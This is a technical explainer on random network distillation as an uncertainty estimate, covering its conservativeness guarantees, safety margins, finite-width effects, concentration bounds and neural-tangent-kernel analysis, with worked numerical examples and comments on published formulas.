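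The posterior variance can fall to zero even at infinite width. With a polynomial activation, the network's output is a polynomial of the same degree at every width. For a quadratic activation and three input dimensions, ten noise-free observations are generally enough to determine that polynomial.

### Which guarantee survives

When the target network has finite width, the amortized guarantee still holds relative to the distribution of functions that the random weights actually produce, but the strict guarantee does not. Deviations from the strict guarantee are small when the hidden layers have many more units than the training set has points, and they make the uncertainty too low when the task's labels are larger than the target's typical outputs.

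Neither guarantee holds for every predictor relative to the limiting Gaussian process, because a predictor that recovered the target's network weights could have an error below the Gaussian-process value. This cannot happen if the predictor's output is a weighted sum of the target's training values. The expected error of such a predictor depends on the target only through its covariance, and the smallest possible value is the Gaussian-process posterior variance for that covariance. A target with one hidden layer has exactly the NNGP covariance at every width, so even when the target is narrow, the expected error is never below the limiting process's posterior variance. A very wide network trained by gradient descent is a predictor of this kind, except that its independent random starting function adds to the error. A network of ordinary width does not exactly fit this description, and Zanger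 and colleagues leave the behaviour of finite networks as an open question.

Fixing one set of random hidden layers and redrawing only the Gaussian output weights for each target also makes the target exactly Gaussian at finite width. The strict guarantee then holds relative to the Gaussian process that those layers define. But with m units in the last hidden layer and no output bias, m noise-free training inputs generally determine the output weights, so the posterior variance is zero and the guarantee holds trivially.

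## How many random targets are enough

Both guarantees apply to the average over random targets, and the estimate from the few targets a user draws can fall well below that average. To compensate, the user can add a safety margin or average over more outputs. The amount needed depends on the assumptions about the errors. With almost no assumptions, a small margin is enough only with tens of thousands of target-predictor pairs, but if the errors are independent and Gaussian, a few dozen outputs can be enough.

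### A margin with few assumptions

By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity with variance at most v is more than t away from its mean with probability at most v/t², whatever its distribution. Setting this bound equal to δ gives t = √(v/δ).

Applied to the distillation error, the inequality gives a guarantee for a finite sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is no more than √(v/δ) below its expectation. For a Gaussian-process target, Proposition 1 places the expectation at or above the posterior variance V. Therefore, with the same probability,

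V ≤ estimate + √(v_UB/δ)

where v_UB is an upper bound on the variance of the estimate. Ciosek and colleagues state this result as Corollary 1, but the printed formula appears to add v_UB/√δ, without taking the square root of v_UB. The units show that the square root belongs there. Doubling every network's outputs multiplies the estimate by 4 but its variance by 16, so only the square root of the variance is on the same scale as the estimate. When v_UB is above 1, the printed margin is larger than necessary, which is safe. When v_UB is below 1, the printed margin is too small.

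Lemma 2 of the same paper gives a value for v_UB if the predictor's outputs stay within a fixed range. With a prior variance of 1 and outputs between −1 and 1, v_UB is about 33.9/B. Increasing the number of outputs M does not reduce v_UB, because the outputs of one network may rise and fall together, and averaging them may then not reduce the variance. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margins are as follows:

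| Pairs (B) | v_UB | Correct margin | Margin as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9 | 26 | 152 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 8.2 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| 68,000 | 0.0005 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

For a Gaussian process, the posterior variance cannot exceed the prior variance, which is 1 here. A margin above 1 therefore adds no information, and the correct margin falls below 1 only above about 680 pairs. A margin of 0.1 requires roughly 68,000 pairs. The printed formula suggests that 1,500 pairs are enough, but the correct margin for 1,500 pairs is about 0.67.

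Fewer pairs are enough if the predictor's output lies between −1 and 1. Its error is then at most |f| + 1 in size, where f is the target's output, so the variance of the squared error is at most the average of (|f| + 1)⁴. For a Gaussian f with variance 1, that average is 19.6. Using 19.6 in place of 33.9 reduces the requirement from 68,000 pairs to 39,000.

The remaining pairs are needed mostly because the bound must cover every bounded predictor, however bad. In the one-point example, a predictor that outputs the posterior mean has squared errors with a variance of 2 × 0.36², or about 0.26. With that variance, Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of 0.1 at about 520 pairs. (Lemma 2 does not cover this predictor, because its outputs are unbounded.) But a user can't insert 0.26, because calculating it requires the posterior variance, which is unknown.

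Lemma 2 also needs the prior variance at the test input, which the user usually has to estimate from the outputs of random networks. With 100 independent Gaussian outputs, the standard error of that estimate is about 14% of the true variance. If the estimate is too low, the margin is too low as well, and the stated 95% confidence is only approximate.

### The margin used in practice

With one to ten pairs, the margin from Lemma 2 is far too large to be useful. The formula that Ciosek and colleagues use in practice replaces it with a margin calculated from the sample:

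estimate + β × spread − noise variance

The spread is the standard deviation of the errors across the B pairs, and the user chooses the constant β. The last term is for targets with artificial noise added to imitate noisy task labels. Errors measured against the noisy values include that noise, which the subtraction removes. If the targets are noise-free, there is no noise to remove, and subtracting the task's noise variance could take the result below the posterior variance.

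Ciosek and colleagues found that a single pair was often sufficient in their experiments. But a single pair has no spread, so the margin is zero for every β, leaving only the error. The experiments may show that this error is useful for ranking inputs or detecting unfamiliar ones, but Corollary 1 provides no useful guarantee about it, because the corollary requires a margin of 26 at B = 1.

Two pairs are enough to compute a spread, but not a reliable one. Suppose each pair has one output, the errors are Gaussian and β is 1. The spread is half the difference between the two squared errors, so adding it to their average gives the larger of the two. This is still below the expected squared error whenever both squared errors are, which happens 47% of the time. The average alone would be too low 63% of the time. The improvement is limited because the spread is computed from the same errors as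 the average, so when both errors happen to be small, the spread is small too.

Training more pairs makes the estimate of the spread more reliable but does not shrink it, because the spread measures variation between pairs, not the uncertainty of their average. A fixed β therefore adds about the same margin however many pairs the user trains. To match Chebyshev's inequality, β should be 1/√(δB), which at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) is 1.4 for 10 pairs and 0.45 for 100.

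### If the errors are Gaussian and independent

Zanger and colleagues prove that in the infinite-width limit, the errors on the M outputs at a given input are independent Gaussians with mean zero and the same variance. The average of their squares therefore follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with M degrees of freedom, as does the variance of a finite ensemble. With B independent pairs, there are k = MB degrees of freedom.

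The only other parameter of this law is the expected error, which sets the scale, so the relative size of the fluctuations depends only on k. Their standard deviation is √(2/k) times the expected error.

| k | Relative standard deviation | Chance of falling below half the expected error | Chance of falling below a tenth | Factor for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141% | 52% | 25% | 254 |
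| 10 | 45% | 11% | 0.02% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 14% | 0.0007% | negligible | 1.28 |
| 512 | 6% | negligible | negligible | 1.11 |

Instead of adding a margin, the user can multiply the estimate by the factor in the last column. The result then falls below the expected error only 5% of the time. This method doesn't require a limit on the predictor's outputs or a value for the prior variance, and it requires far fewer independent outputs than the general bound. In the one-point example, if the expected error is 0.36, about 60 independent outputs are enough to keep the estimate from falling more than 0.1 below it, with 95% probability.

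A single output is close to useless, since a quarter of the time it gives less than a tenth of the expected error. With 512 outputs, the remaining variation is small enough for most purposes. Zanger and colleagues used a single model with 512 outputs in one of their simulations and expected a small discrepancy. By the chi-squared law, the discrepancy should be about 6% at a typical input.

How often the estimate falls below the posterior variance, rather than below the expected error, depends on the excess term. With no excess, the estimate is below the posterior variance 68% of the time at k = 1, 56% at k = 10 and 51% at k = 512. It is too low more than half the time even though it is correct on average, because a few large errors raise the average.

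The estimate is less likely to fall below the posterior variance when the predictor has its own random starting function. In the one-point example, the starting function raised the expected error to 0.72, twice the posterior variance. The estimate is then too low only if it falls below half its expected value, which happens 11% of the time at k = 10 and almost never at k = 100. A user who halves the distillation error to correct for the excess loses this safety margin.

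All these probabilities are for one input, fixed in advance. A robot that uses the estimate at 1,000 inputs has 1,000 chances of getting a low value. A simple way to allow for this is to divide the 5% risk equally among the inputs. The factor then rises from 2.5 to about 13 at k = 10, but only from 1.11 to 1.29 at k = 512, and it holds even for the lowest of the 1,000 estimates. With Chebyshev's inequality and Lemma 2, dividing the risk this way would raise the number of pairs needed for a margin of 0.1 from 68,000 to 68 million.

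Averaging the estimates from successive inputs is a poor substitute for more outputs, because the same networks produce every estimate and similar inputs have similar errors. If the error is low by chance on one camera frame, it will probably be low on the next few.

### Why 512 outputs count for fewer

At ordinary widths, k = MB overstates the independent information, because the shared hidden layers give all M outputs of a target the same random scale. In *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, Nica and Ortmann (2026) calculate how strongly dependent this makes the outputs.

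For ReLU networks with ℓ hidden layers of n units each, and one input scaled so that each output has variance 1, the covariance between the squares of two outputs is exactly

c = (1 + 5/n)^ℓ − 1

Nica and Ortmann compared this formula with simulations of about two million pairs of outputs at width 64. At a depth of four, c is about 0.35. Yaida's first-order formula gives 0.31, so the dependence grows slightly faster with depth than it does in Yaida's formula.

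From c one can calculate how many independent outputs the M outputs of an untrained target are worth. The average of their squares has a relative variance of c + 2(1 + c)/M, while k independent Gaussian outputs would give 2/k. Equating the two gives

effective k = 2 / (c + 2(1 + c)/M)

As M grows, the second term in the denominator vanishes but c remains. For two hidden layers of 512 units, c is about 0.02.

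| Outputs (M) | Effective k |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 512 | 85 |
| unlimited | 102 |

With 512 outputs, the relative standard deviation is about 15% rather than 6%. Adding more outputs to the same network barely reduces it. In a network with four hidden layers of 64 units, the effective k can't exceed about 6, however many outputs there are.

Separate pairs have separate hidden layers, so their effective values of k add up. Six pairs with 512 outputs each have about the same effective k as 512 independent outputs. When the effective k is close to the maximum for the existing pairs, training another pair is the only way to raise it without changing the architecture.

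These figures describe the target's outputs, but the distillation error also depends on the predictor. A predictor with the same architecture and independent starting weights adds a second random scale, which partly averages out the first. Before training, this raises the effective k of the distillation error from 85 to about 145. The formula does not give the value after training, but some dependence between outputs should remain. Nica and Ortmann find that the squares of two outputs are positively correlated even when they come from different inputs, including orthogonal ones. A target with large values at the training inputs therefore tends to have large values at the test input too, so the error left after training is likely to be larger on all outputs together.

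A user who trains several pairs can measure the effect directly. If the estimates from individual pairs have mean a and standard deviation s at some input, each pair is equivalent to roughly 2(a/s)² independent outputs there. For example, if s is 20% of a, each pair is equivalent to about 50 independent outputs, even if it has 512 outputs. This figure is very rough with only a few pairs.

### Estimates that are low by coincidence

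Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2023), in *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control*, got low estimates when they tested whether random network distillation could judge a controller's reliability. The controller learned to steer a simulated point mass to a goal inside a square 800 units wide. One target-predictor pair took the state as input, and a second took features from the controller's hidden layers. The tests included starting positions up to 700 units from the goal along each axis, well outside the training area.

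The error on the features was lower closer to the goal, where the agent had the most experience, but the error on the state itself did not follow the amount of experience. Even before training, when every state was unknown, some regions had low values. Yoshioka and Hashimoto concluded that the uncertainty can be low for an unknown state by coincidence. They also found that the range of values depends on the networks' initial weights, which makes it hard to set a threshold that works for every model. They mapped a trained and an untrained model, which shows that unknown regions can have low values but not how often this happens.

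One proposed method starts the two networks with identical weights, then trains their outputs to differ on familiar states, so a large difference indicates reliability. The difference starts at zero everywhere, so there is no chance variation before training. The proposal includes no theorem relating the difference to a posterior variance.

Low values before training can occur by chance or because the expected error is itself low in some regions. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) calculates the expected error before training for linear networks. If the weights are independent and have equal variance, this error is proportional to the squared length of the input. Inputs near zero then have a low expected error for every target, and averaging over more targets does not help. Redrawing the networks several times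 can distinguish the two causes, because regions that are low by chance will move and regions with a low expected error will stay where they are.

Yang and colleagues attribute the uneven error before training to extreme values in a single target network. They instead train one predictor on several fixed targets, so that it learns their mean, and measure the error against that mean. In their test, this made the error before training more even. Its divergence from a uniform distribution, which is zero if the error is the same everywhere, fell from 0.038 to 0.007. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the same method for imitation learning.

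The linear calculation does not explain this improvement. In it, the expected error has the same factor of (1 + 1/N) at every input, where N is the number of targets. More targets therefore reduce the absolute differences between inputs by at most half, but leave the relative differences unchanged.

Merging targets in this way also weakens the guarantee. The mean of N independent targets has a posterior variance of V/N, compared with V for a single target. In the one-point example with ten targets, a predictor that outputs the posterior mean of the merged target has an expected error of 0.036, a tenth of the original posterior variance. A random starting function would add to this error, but the guarantee no longer rules out an estimate that low. Corollary 1 therefore requires the user to use B separate predictors, each with its own target, and to square the errors before averaging them.

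## What a predictor able to fit the target adds

The conservativeness guarantees hold even for a predictor that always outputs zero, whose error never falls no matter how much data arrives. For the error to fall where data are plentiful, the predictor must also fit the target. Ciosek and colleagues add this assumption to prove concentration.

### The concentration result

Proposition 2 of the 2020 paper makes three main assumptions:

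- The predictor fits its target on the training inputs, however many there are. If the targets are noise-free, the training error (the average squared error on the training inputs) is zero.
- The predictor is bounded, so its outputs stay within a fixed range.
- The predictor is Lipschitz continuous with a constant L that does not grow with the data. This means that its outputs at two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them.

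Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, the uncertainty estimate converges to zero with probability 1 as the number of training inputs N and the number of pairs B go to infinity.

Without the Lipschitz condition, fitting the training inputs would not be enough. Suppose a predictor is zero except for a narrow spike around each training input, where it reaches the correct value. Its training error is zero for any N, but if the spikes narrow fast enough as N grows, its expected error at a new input stays near the prior variance. The Lipschitz condition excludes this predictor because the spikes get steeper as they narrow.

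When the fit is exact, the predictor equals the target at every training input. If the target is also Lipschitz, the difference between them can grow only at a limited rate with distance from a training input. The error at x is therefore at most a constant times the distance to the nearest training input, so it falls as the training inputs fill the space.

Lemma 4 also covers predictors with some training error left. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training inputs, it bounds the average error at new inputs from the same distribution by an expression of the form

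training error + C/N^(1/K) + C′√(log(1/δ)/N)

where K is the number of input dimensions, and C and C′ depend on the Lipschitz constant and the range of the outputs but not on N.

The last term is the usual sampling error. For a function fixed in advance, the average over N random inputs differs from the average over the whole distribution by an amount of order 1/√N. But training chooses the predictor because it does well on those inputs, so its training error may be misleadingly low. The middle term allows for this by covering every function that training might have chosen.

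Its size comes from the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. One gives each training input a random sign s, +1 or −1, and looks for the function g in the class whose values agree best with the signs:

R = E[ max over g of |(1/N) Σ s_i g(x_i)| ]

If the class contains every function with values between −1 and 1, some function matches all the signs and R is 1 for any N. If it contains only constant functions in that range, R is about 0.8/√N. For Lipschitz functions, R lies between these values. A Lipschitz function cannot match opposite signs at two inputs that are close together, so R falls as the inputs become denser.

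The bound depends on the complexity of the squared error, not of the predictor. Squaring a bounded quantity increases the complexity by at most a constant factor, which is one use of the assumption that the outputs are bounded.

If the training error is zero, the rest of the bound goes to zero as N grows. When targets are noise-free, this decrease comes mostly from the extra data. Once every pair's error is near zero, the average error and the spread that the practical formula adds as a margin are also near zero.

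### How much data the bound requires

The middle term shrinks very slowly in high dimensions. Halving it takes 2^K times as much data.

| Input dimensions (K) | Data needed to halve the middle term | N^(−1/K) at N = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 0.34 |
| 784 | about 10^236 times | 0.986 |
| 3,072 | about 10^925 times | 0.996 |

The last two rows correspond to small greyscale images of handwritten digits and to the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset. Training on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images instead of one reduces the middle term by less than half a percent. So although the lemma proves that the average error eventually falls, it gives no useful figure for any realistic image dataset.

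The slow rate comes from the size of the Lipschitz class. Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, study a close relative of the Rademacher complexity. It equals the average distance between paired points when the points of one random sample are matched with those of another to minimize the total distance. In a cube with K ≥ 3 dimensions, each of N random points is typically about N^(−1/K) from its nearest neighbor, and the average distance between paired points shrinks at exactly this rate, so a better analysis cannot improve the rate for the class as a whole.

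Real predictors may do much better for three reasons, one of which is that an exact fit allows a faster rate than the lemma's. By the nearest-neighbour argument, the error is at most proportional to N^(−1/K), so the squared error is at most proportional to N^(−2/K). At K = 10, halving this bound on the squared error takes 32 times the data, compared with 1,024 times at the lemma's rate. At K = 3,072, it still takes an impractical 2^1,536 times the data.

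The data may also have fewer effective dimensions than coordinates. One of von Luxburg and Bousquet's bounds depends only on how many small balls are needed to cover the input space. If the images lie near a 10-dimensional surface, the relevant K is closer to 10 than to 3,072.

Finally, the networks may belong to a much smaller class than all Lipschitz functions. Von Luxburg and Bousquet consider weighted sums of distances to reference points, with a limit on the total size of the weights. They derive a complexity of order 1/√N in any dimension, so quadrupling the data halves it. Lemma 4 does not establish anything similar for neural networks, and the class must still be large enough to contain the target.

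Because the target can label any input, one can check whether the error has fallen by running both networks on held-out inputs and averaging the error, without relying on the bound. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* reserves a tenth of its data for validation, which makes this check possible. If the held-out error is far above the training error, the predictor needs more data. If both are high, it has not fitted the target.

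### An average over familiar inputs

Lemma 4 limits the average error on inputs from the training distribution. An average error of 0.01 would allow up to 2.8% of those inputs to have an error of 0.36. The lemma sets no limit on the error for inputs that the training distribution never produces.

In the one-point example, if every new training example is a copy of the same input, a predictor that fits that input has an average error of zero on those copies, but the posterior variance at the test input stays at 0.36. The expected error at an input is never below the posterior variance there, so concentration is possible only at inputs where the posterior variance goes to zero.

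Proposition 2 concerns the estimate at a particular input, where a small average error does not guarantee a small error. Under the Lipschitz condition, a large error at one input means the error is also large in a small region around it, which raises the average whenever the training distribution reaches that region. So if the average error goes to zero, the error also goes to zero at every input whose surroundings keep receiving data, though this may take a very long time in rarely visited regions.

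### Giving the predictor enough capacity

The predictor can reach zero training error on arbitrarily large training sets only if some setting of its weights reproduces the target. If the two networks have the same architecture, the target's own weights are such a setting.

The extra layers that Ciosek and colleagues add to the predictor preserve this property only if they can pass the target's outputs through unchanged. A ReLU layer replaces negative values with zero, but the layer before it can add a constant large enough to make every value positive, and the layer after it can subtract that constant. This works on any bounded set of inputs if each extra layer has at least as many units as the target has outputs. In the robot method, the predictor copies the target's first three layers and then adds layers of 2,048 and 1,024 units, so it can represent any target of that architecture with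 up to 1,024 outputs.

A limit on the predictor's outputs can also prevent an exact fit. The earlier calculation of the number of pairs needed for a safety margin assumed outputs between −1 and 1. A Gaussian target with variance 1 is outside that range 32% of the time, so even the best predictor has an expected training error of about 0.15, which hurts concentration. Widening the range to between −3 and 3 reduces this error to about 0.0004, but it also raises the variance bound used to calculate the margin from 19.6 to about 243. A margin of 0.1 then requires about 490,000 pairs instead of 39,000.

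One negative result may be due to a predictor that was too small. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) tried using the distillation error to penalize unfamiliar actions in simulated robot tasks. It did not separate recorded actions from others well enough, so they used the reconstruction error of a different kind of network instead. They suggested a different reason for the failure, which was that random networks capture meaningful features of images but perhaps not of continuous robot states and actions.

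Nikulin and colleagues repeated the experiment on data from a simulated walking robot, with four layers in both the predictor and the target, and got the opposite result. The distillation error distinguished recorded actions from random and perturbed ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 networks did. The only relevant difference they found in the code released by Rezaeifar and colleagues was that the predictor had two layers fewer than the target. They could not confirm that this caused the earlier result, because the earlier paper did not list the settings it used. But an undersized predictor would be expected to make the actions harder to distinguish, because it can leave a large error on the recorded actions too.

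### When training stops short

The existence of suitable weights does not mean that gradient descent will find them. For very wide networks, Zanger and colleagues give an explicit formula for the errors on the training inputs after training for time t:

errors at time t = exp(−αtΘ) × errors at the start

Here α is the learning rate and Θ is the matrix of NTK values between the training inputs. The errors go to zero if Θ is positive definite, but some patterns of error disappear much faster than others. For example, if two training inputs have NTK values of 1 with themselves and 0.8 with each other, the average of their errors decays at a rate of 1.8α and the difference between them at only 0.2α. When the average has fallen to 1% of its starting value, 60% of the difference remains. If the inputs are more alike, with an NTK value of 0.99 between them, the difference decays 199 times more slowly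 than the average.

The last thing the predictor learns is how the target differs between similar inputs, and a larger training set usually contains more inputs that are similar to each other. The formula also assumes infinitely small training steps on a fixed dataset. An exploring agent keeps adding new states to its dataset, so its predictor may never finish fitting the old ones.

In the one-point example, suppose the predictor starts at zero everywhere and training stops early. If it has learned a fraction p of the target's value at the training input, it outputs 0.8p times that value at the test input. Writing e for the training error, (1 − p)², the expected error at the test input is

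0.36 + 0.64e

The table includes two values of e from Ciosek and colleagues' experiments: 0.57 on the full CIFAR-10 task and 0.03 on a subset of 75 images.

| Training error | Expected error at the test input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.57 | 0.72 | 1.3 |
| 0.03 | 0.38 | 13 |
| 0 | 0.36 | unlimited |

The estimate is conservative in every row, but with a training error of 0.57, it is almost as high for an input the predictor has trained on as for one it has never seen. A system that asks for help when the estimate exceeds 0.3 would do so for both. The CIFAR-10 values only illustrate the arithmetic, because the photographs do not have the example's correlation of 0.8 and the meaning of 0.57 depends on the scale of the target's outputs. If those outputs had a variance of 1, the predictor would have accounted for a little under half of it.

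The two training errors also show a difficulty with applying Proposition 2. Its proof assumes the fit stays perfect as the training set grows, but here the fit was much worse on the larger dataset. Lemma 4 adds the training error to its bound, so on the full task the bound is at least 0.57, however many images there are. If the targets were noise-free and the predictor could represent them, zero error was attainable, so the remaining error came from training, not the architecture. The estimate may still rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones, which is what detection tests on CIFAR-10 measure.

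Longer training is the obvious way to improve the predictor's fit. A simpler target would be easier to fit, but it would change the prior and therefore the posterior variance that the estimate is supposed to equal or exceed.

However, a perfect fit can make exploration harder. Yang and colleagues observe that after many updates to the predictor, the remaining errors may not reflect how often the agent has visited each state, so the agent struggles to tell rarely visited states from common ones. This agrees with the Bayesian calculation. One visit reveals the exact value of a noise-free target, so the posterior variance at that state drops to zero and stays there. A gradual decline in the bonus over repeated visits to exactly the same state therefore reflects incomplete training.

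### Leftover training error is not noise

The practical formula for the uncertainty estimate subtracts the variance of any artificial noise in the targets. Under Proposition 2's assumptions, the training error equals this variance, so a user might subtract whatever training error remains instead. The estimate would then be zero at a typical training input, which would look like concentration.

If the targets are noise-free, this subtraction can break the guarantee. In the one-point example, a predictor that can only output zero has an expected error of 1 at both inputs. Subtracting the training error of 1 gives an estimate of 0 at the test input, so a system using that estimate would treat the input as fully known even though the posterior variance there is 0.36.

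Partial training has the same effect to a smaller degree. Subtracting the training error e from 0.36 + 0.64e leaves 0.36(1 − e), which is below the posterior variance of 0.36 whenever e is above zero. The estimate is 0.15 when e = 0.57, less than half the posterior variance, and 0.35 when e = 0.03.

Artificial noise adds the same amount to the expected error at every input, but underfitting does not. In this example underfitting adds e at the training input but only 0.64e at the test input, so subtracting e from both removes too much at the test input. The correct amount to subtract there is the excess term at that input, but calculating it requires the posterior mean, which the user does not have.

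## Random network distillation and the infinite-width results

Random network distillation (RND) is the same procedure with a single target-predictor pair, so B = 1 and all the averaging is over the pair's M outputs. Proposition 1 therefore applies, and for a Gaussian-process target the expected distillation error is at least the posterior variance. For infinitely wide networks, Zanger and colleagues replace this inequality with an exact formula. Under this formula, the error is more than twice the variance of one Bayesian posterior and less than half the variance of another.

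The formula also settles a question that Burda and colleagues left open when they introduced RND. They suggested interpreting the distillation error as an ensemble's uncertainty about predicting the constant zero function, where the M outputs are ensemble members that share hidden layers. Since a real task's labels are not zero, it was unclear whether this uncertainty was related to the task.

### What RND leaves out

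RND, as Burda and colleagues used it for exploration, lacks the 2020 method's noise term, safety margin and fixed training set.

The missing noise term matters when the task's labels are noisy. A frozen target gives exact labels, so RND treats each training input as if it revealed the function's true value. In the one-point example, a fitted predictor has zero error at the training input, but if the task's label has noise of variance 0.5, the posterior variance there is 0.33. Adding 0.5 to the error accounts for the noise in a future label, but not for the 0.33 of variance that remains in the function's value after observing the noisy training label. Accounting for that requires adding artificial noise to the target's outputs during training, as Ciosek and colleagues allow.

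RND uses a single pair of networks, so it has no spread between pairs from which to compute a safety margin. An agent that only ranks states by novelty doesn't need one. Burda and colleagues divide the novelty reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its accumulated total, because the scale of the error differs between games and over time. The result is no longer comparable with a variance. For example, an error of 0.80 divided by 4 is 0.20, which is below the posterior variance of 0.36 in the one-point example. A system that compares the error with a fixed threshold should use the undivided error.

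They also normalise the inputs, because the frozen target can't adapt to their scale and its outputs might otherwise barely vary. They subtract a running mean from each input dimension, divide by a running standard deviation, and clip the result to between −5 and 5. Because of the clipping, RND can't detect how extreme a reading is beyond those limits. For example, sensor readings 6 and 60 standard deviations above the mean both become 5, so if the predictor has learned the first, its error on the second is also zero. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because under this prior the function has the same value at both readings.

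The predictor trains on states that the agent collects, and the agent chooses where to go partly by the distillation error. The training inputs therefore depend on the target, whereas the 2020 proof assumes they are fixed. The lower bound still holds if the agent has used the target's values only at states in its records, because its choices then give no information about the target elsewhere beyond what those states and values already give. At a test input fixed in advance, the expected error is then at least the posterior variance averaged over the datasets the agent might have collected.

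### How a very wide network learns

Burda and colleagues identify four sources of prediction error. When the target is deterministic and the predictor can represent it, the only remaining sources are too little data and imperfect optimisation. For very wide networks, we can calculate how much each contributes using the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

The NTK value for two inputs is the dot product of two gradients:

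Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Each gradient lists how sensitive the network's output at that input is to each weight. If the output at x′ is too high by e, and gradient descent takes a small step of size α to correct it, the output at x changes by −αΘ(x, x′)e. A large NTK value therefore means that correcting the output at one input also changes it at the other.

In an ordinary network, this kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes as they move. In the infinite-width limit it is the same for almost every random start and stays constant throughout training. Each weight moves very little, but there are so many that their combined effect on the output is still large. If u is the network's starting function, training to convergence gives

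final output at x = u(x) + a (labels − u(X))

where a = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹. These are the weights of a Gaussian-process posterior mean, but with the NTK as the kernel in place of the NNGP kernel.

The NTK is the sum of the NNGP kernel and a second valid kernel. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units, so its gradient with respect to the last layer's weights consists of the values of those units. The dot product of two such gradients is the NNGP kernel. The earlier layers contribute the second kernel.

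In the one-point example, the NNGP kernel has variance 1 and covariance 0.8. Suppose the earlier layers add 2 to the variance and 1 to the covariance, so that the NTK has variance 3 and covariance 1.8. A ReLU network with two hidden layers and no biases has almost exactly these values for two inputs of equal length about 44 degrees apart. The trained network then multiplies the training label by 1.8/3 = 0.6, while the NNGP posterior mean multiplies it by 0.8.

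### Half the error is an ensemble's variance

The members of a deep ensemble train on the same data from different random starts, and the variance of their predictions serves as an uncertainty estimate. To find this variance at infinite width, we can rearrange the formula for the final output:

final output at x = a × labels + (u(x) − a u(X))

The first term is the same for every member, so only the bracket varies. The bracket does not contain the labels, so the ensemble's variance is the same whether it is trained to predict zero or anything else. This answers the question about Burda and colleagues' reading, at least for infinitely wide networks. In the one-point example, the variance of the bracket is 1 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.6² = 0.40.

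In RND the labels are the target's outputs, g(X). Subtracting the target's value at x from the predictor's output gives

error at x = (u(x) − a u(X)) − (g(x) − a g(X))

If the two networks have the same architecture and independent random weights, the brackets are independent and have the same variance. The expected squared error is then twice the ensemble variance, or 0.80 in the example. By Theorem 3.1 of Zanger and colleagues, the errors at any set of test inputs are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and their covariance follows from this formula.

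Equation 8 of the paper sets the expected squared error equal to the ensemble variance, mistakenly omitting a factor of one half that appears in the proof sketch beneath it and in Theorem 3.4. In the example, the equation as printed would set 0.80 equal to 0.40.

Theorem 3.4 shows that, for a finite number M of outputs, half the average squared error over the outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of M + 1 separately trained networks. The ensemble needs one extra member because its sample variance requires an estimate of the mean, whereas the mean of the RND errors is known to be zero. Two networks with 512 outputs each can therefore replace an ensemble of 513. Because only the distributions match, the two methods give different estimates in any particular run.

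Zanger and colleagues tested this with networks of increasing width on a made-up regression task with 10 training points and 5,000 test points in three dimensions. They compared the variance of 512 trained networks with the errors of one RND model with 512 outputs. The average squared difference fell sharply as the networks widened, and the trend was visible at widths people use in practice. Because each estimate fluctuates by about 6%, the two estimates would typically differ by about 9% even at infinite width.

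Ten training points are a favourable case, because the departures from Gaussian behaviour calculated earlier depend on the number of training points per hidden unit. The experiment also tests only whether RND agrees with an ensemble, so it would not detect a case where both were overconfident by the same amount.

### At least twice the NNGP posterior variance

Combining the formula for the RND error with Proposition 1 gives a stronger lower limit, which neither paper states. It takes three steps.

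1. The second bracket, g(x) − a g(X), is the error of a predictor that outputs a g(X). This predictor knows only the target's values at the training inputs, so by Proposition 1 its expected squared error is at least the NNGP posterior variance, V.
2. The first bracket has the predictor's starting function in place of the target. Since both functions have the same kernel, its expected square is also at least V.
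3. The brackets are independent and have mean zero, so their expected squares add up to at least 2V.

In the example, the target's bracket contributes 0.40. Of this, 0.36 is the posterior variance, and 0.04 arises because the trained network uses the weight 0.6 instead of 0.8. The predictor's starting function contributes another 0.40. Of the total error of 0.80, 0.36 is due to lack of data, and the other 0.44 comes from gradient descent and the random start. Under Burda and colleagues' classification of error sources, more than half the error therefore comes from the optimisation, even though training has converged and the fit on the training input is perfect.

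Half the expected error is 0.40, which is still above the posterior variance V, so in this limit halving the RND error is still conservative on average. But halving is only safe when both networks have the same starting kernel. If the predictor has extra layers or a different initialisation scale, the two bracketed terms can have different variances.

Halving the expected error can give a value below the posterior variance if the predictor's output starts at zero. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2025) constructs such a predictor by subtracting a network's starting output from its current output. The subtraction leaves the NTK unchanged but requires storing a second copy of the weights. Using this predictor in RND would remove the first bracket, leaving an expected error of 0.40. Halving it would give 0.20, below the posterior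 variance of 0.36.

### The NTK posterior is wider

The NNGP posterior is the Bayesian posterior under the prior that the function is a random network at initialisation. If the prior's kernel is the NTK instead and the labels are noise-free, the posterior mean equals the average prediction of an infinitely large ensemble of very wide networks. For this reason, researchers often treat the NTK posterior as the Bayesian counterpart of a trained network. In the example, the NTK posterior variance is 3 − 1.8²/3 = 1.92.

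He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the three variances always come in the same order:

NNGP posterior variance ≤ ensemble variance ≤ NTK posterior variance

The first inequality also follows from Proposition 1, as in step 1 above. The second follows from splitting the NTK into the NNGP kernel and the earlier layers' kernel. The NTK posterior variance is the variance of h(x) − a h(X), where h is a random function with the NTK as its kernel, so h is the sum of two independent functions, one for each part of the kernel. The NNGP part contributes exactly the ensemble variance, and the other part adds a nonnegative amount. In the example, these contributions are 0.40 and 1.52.

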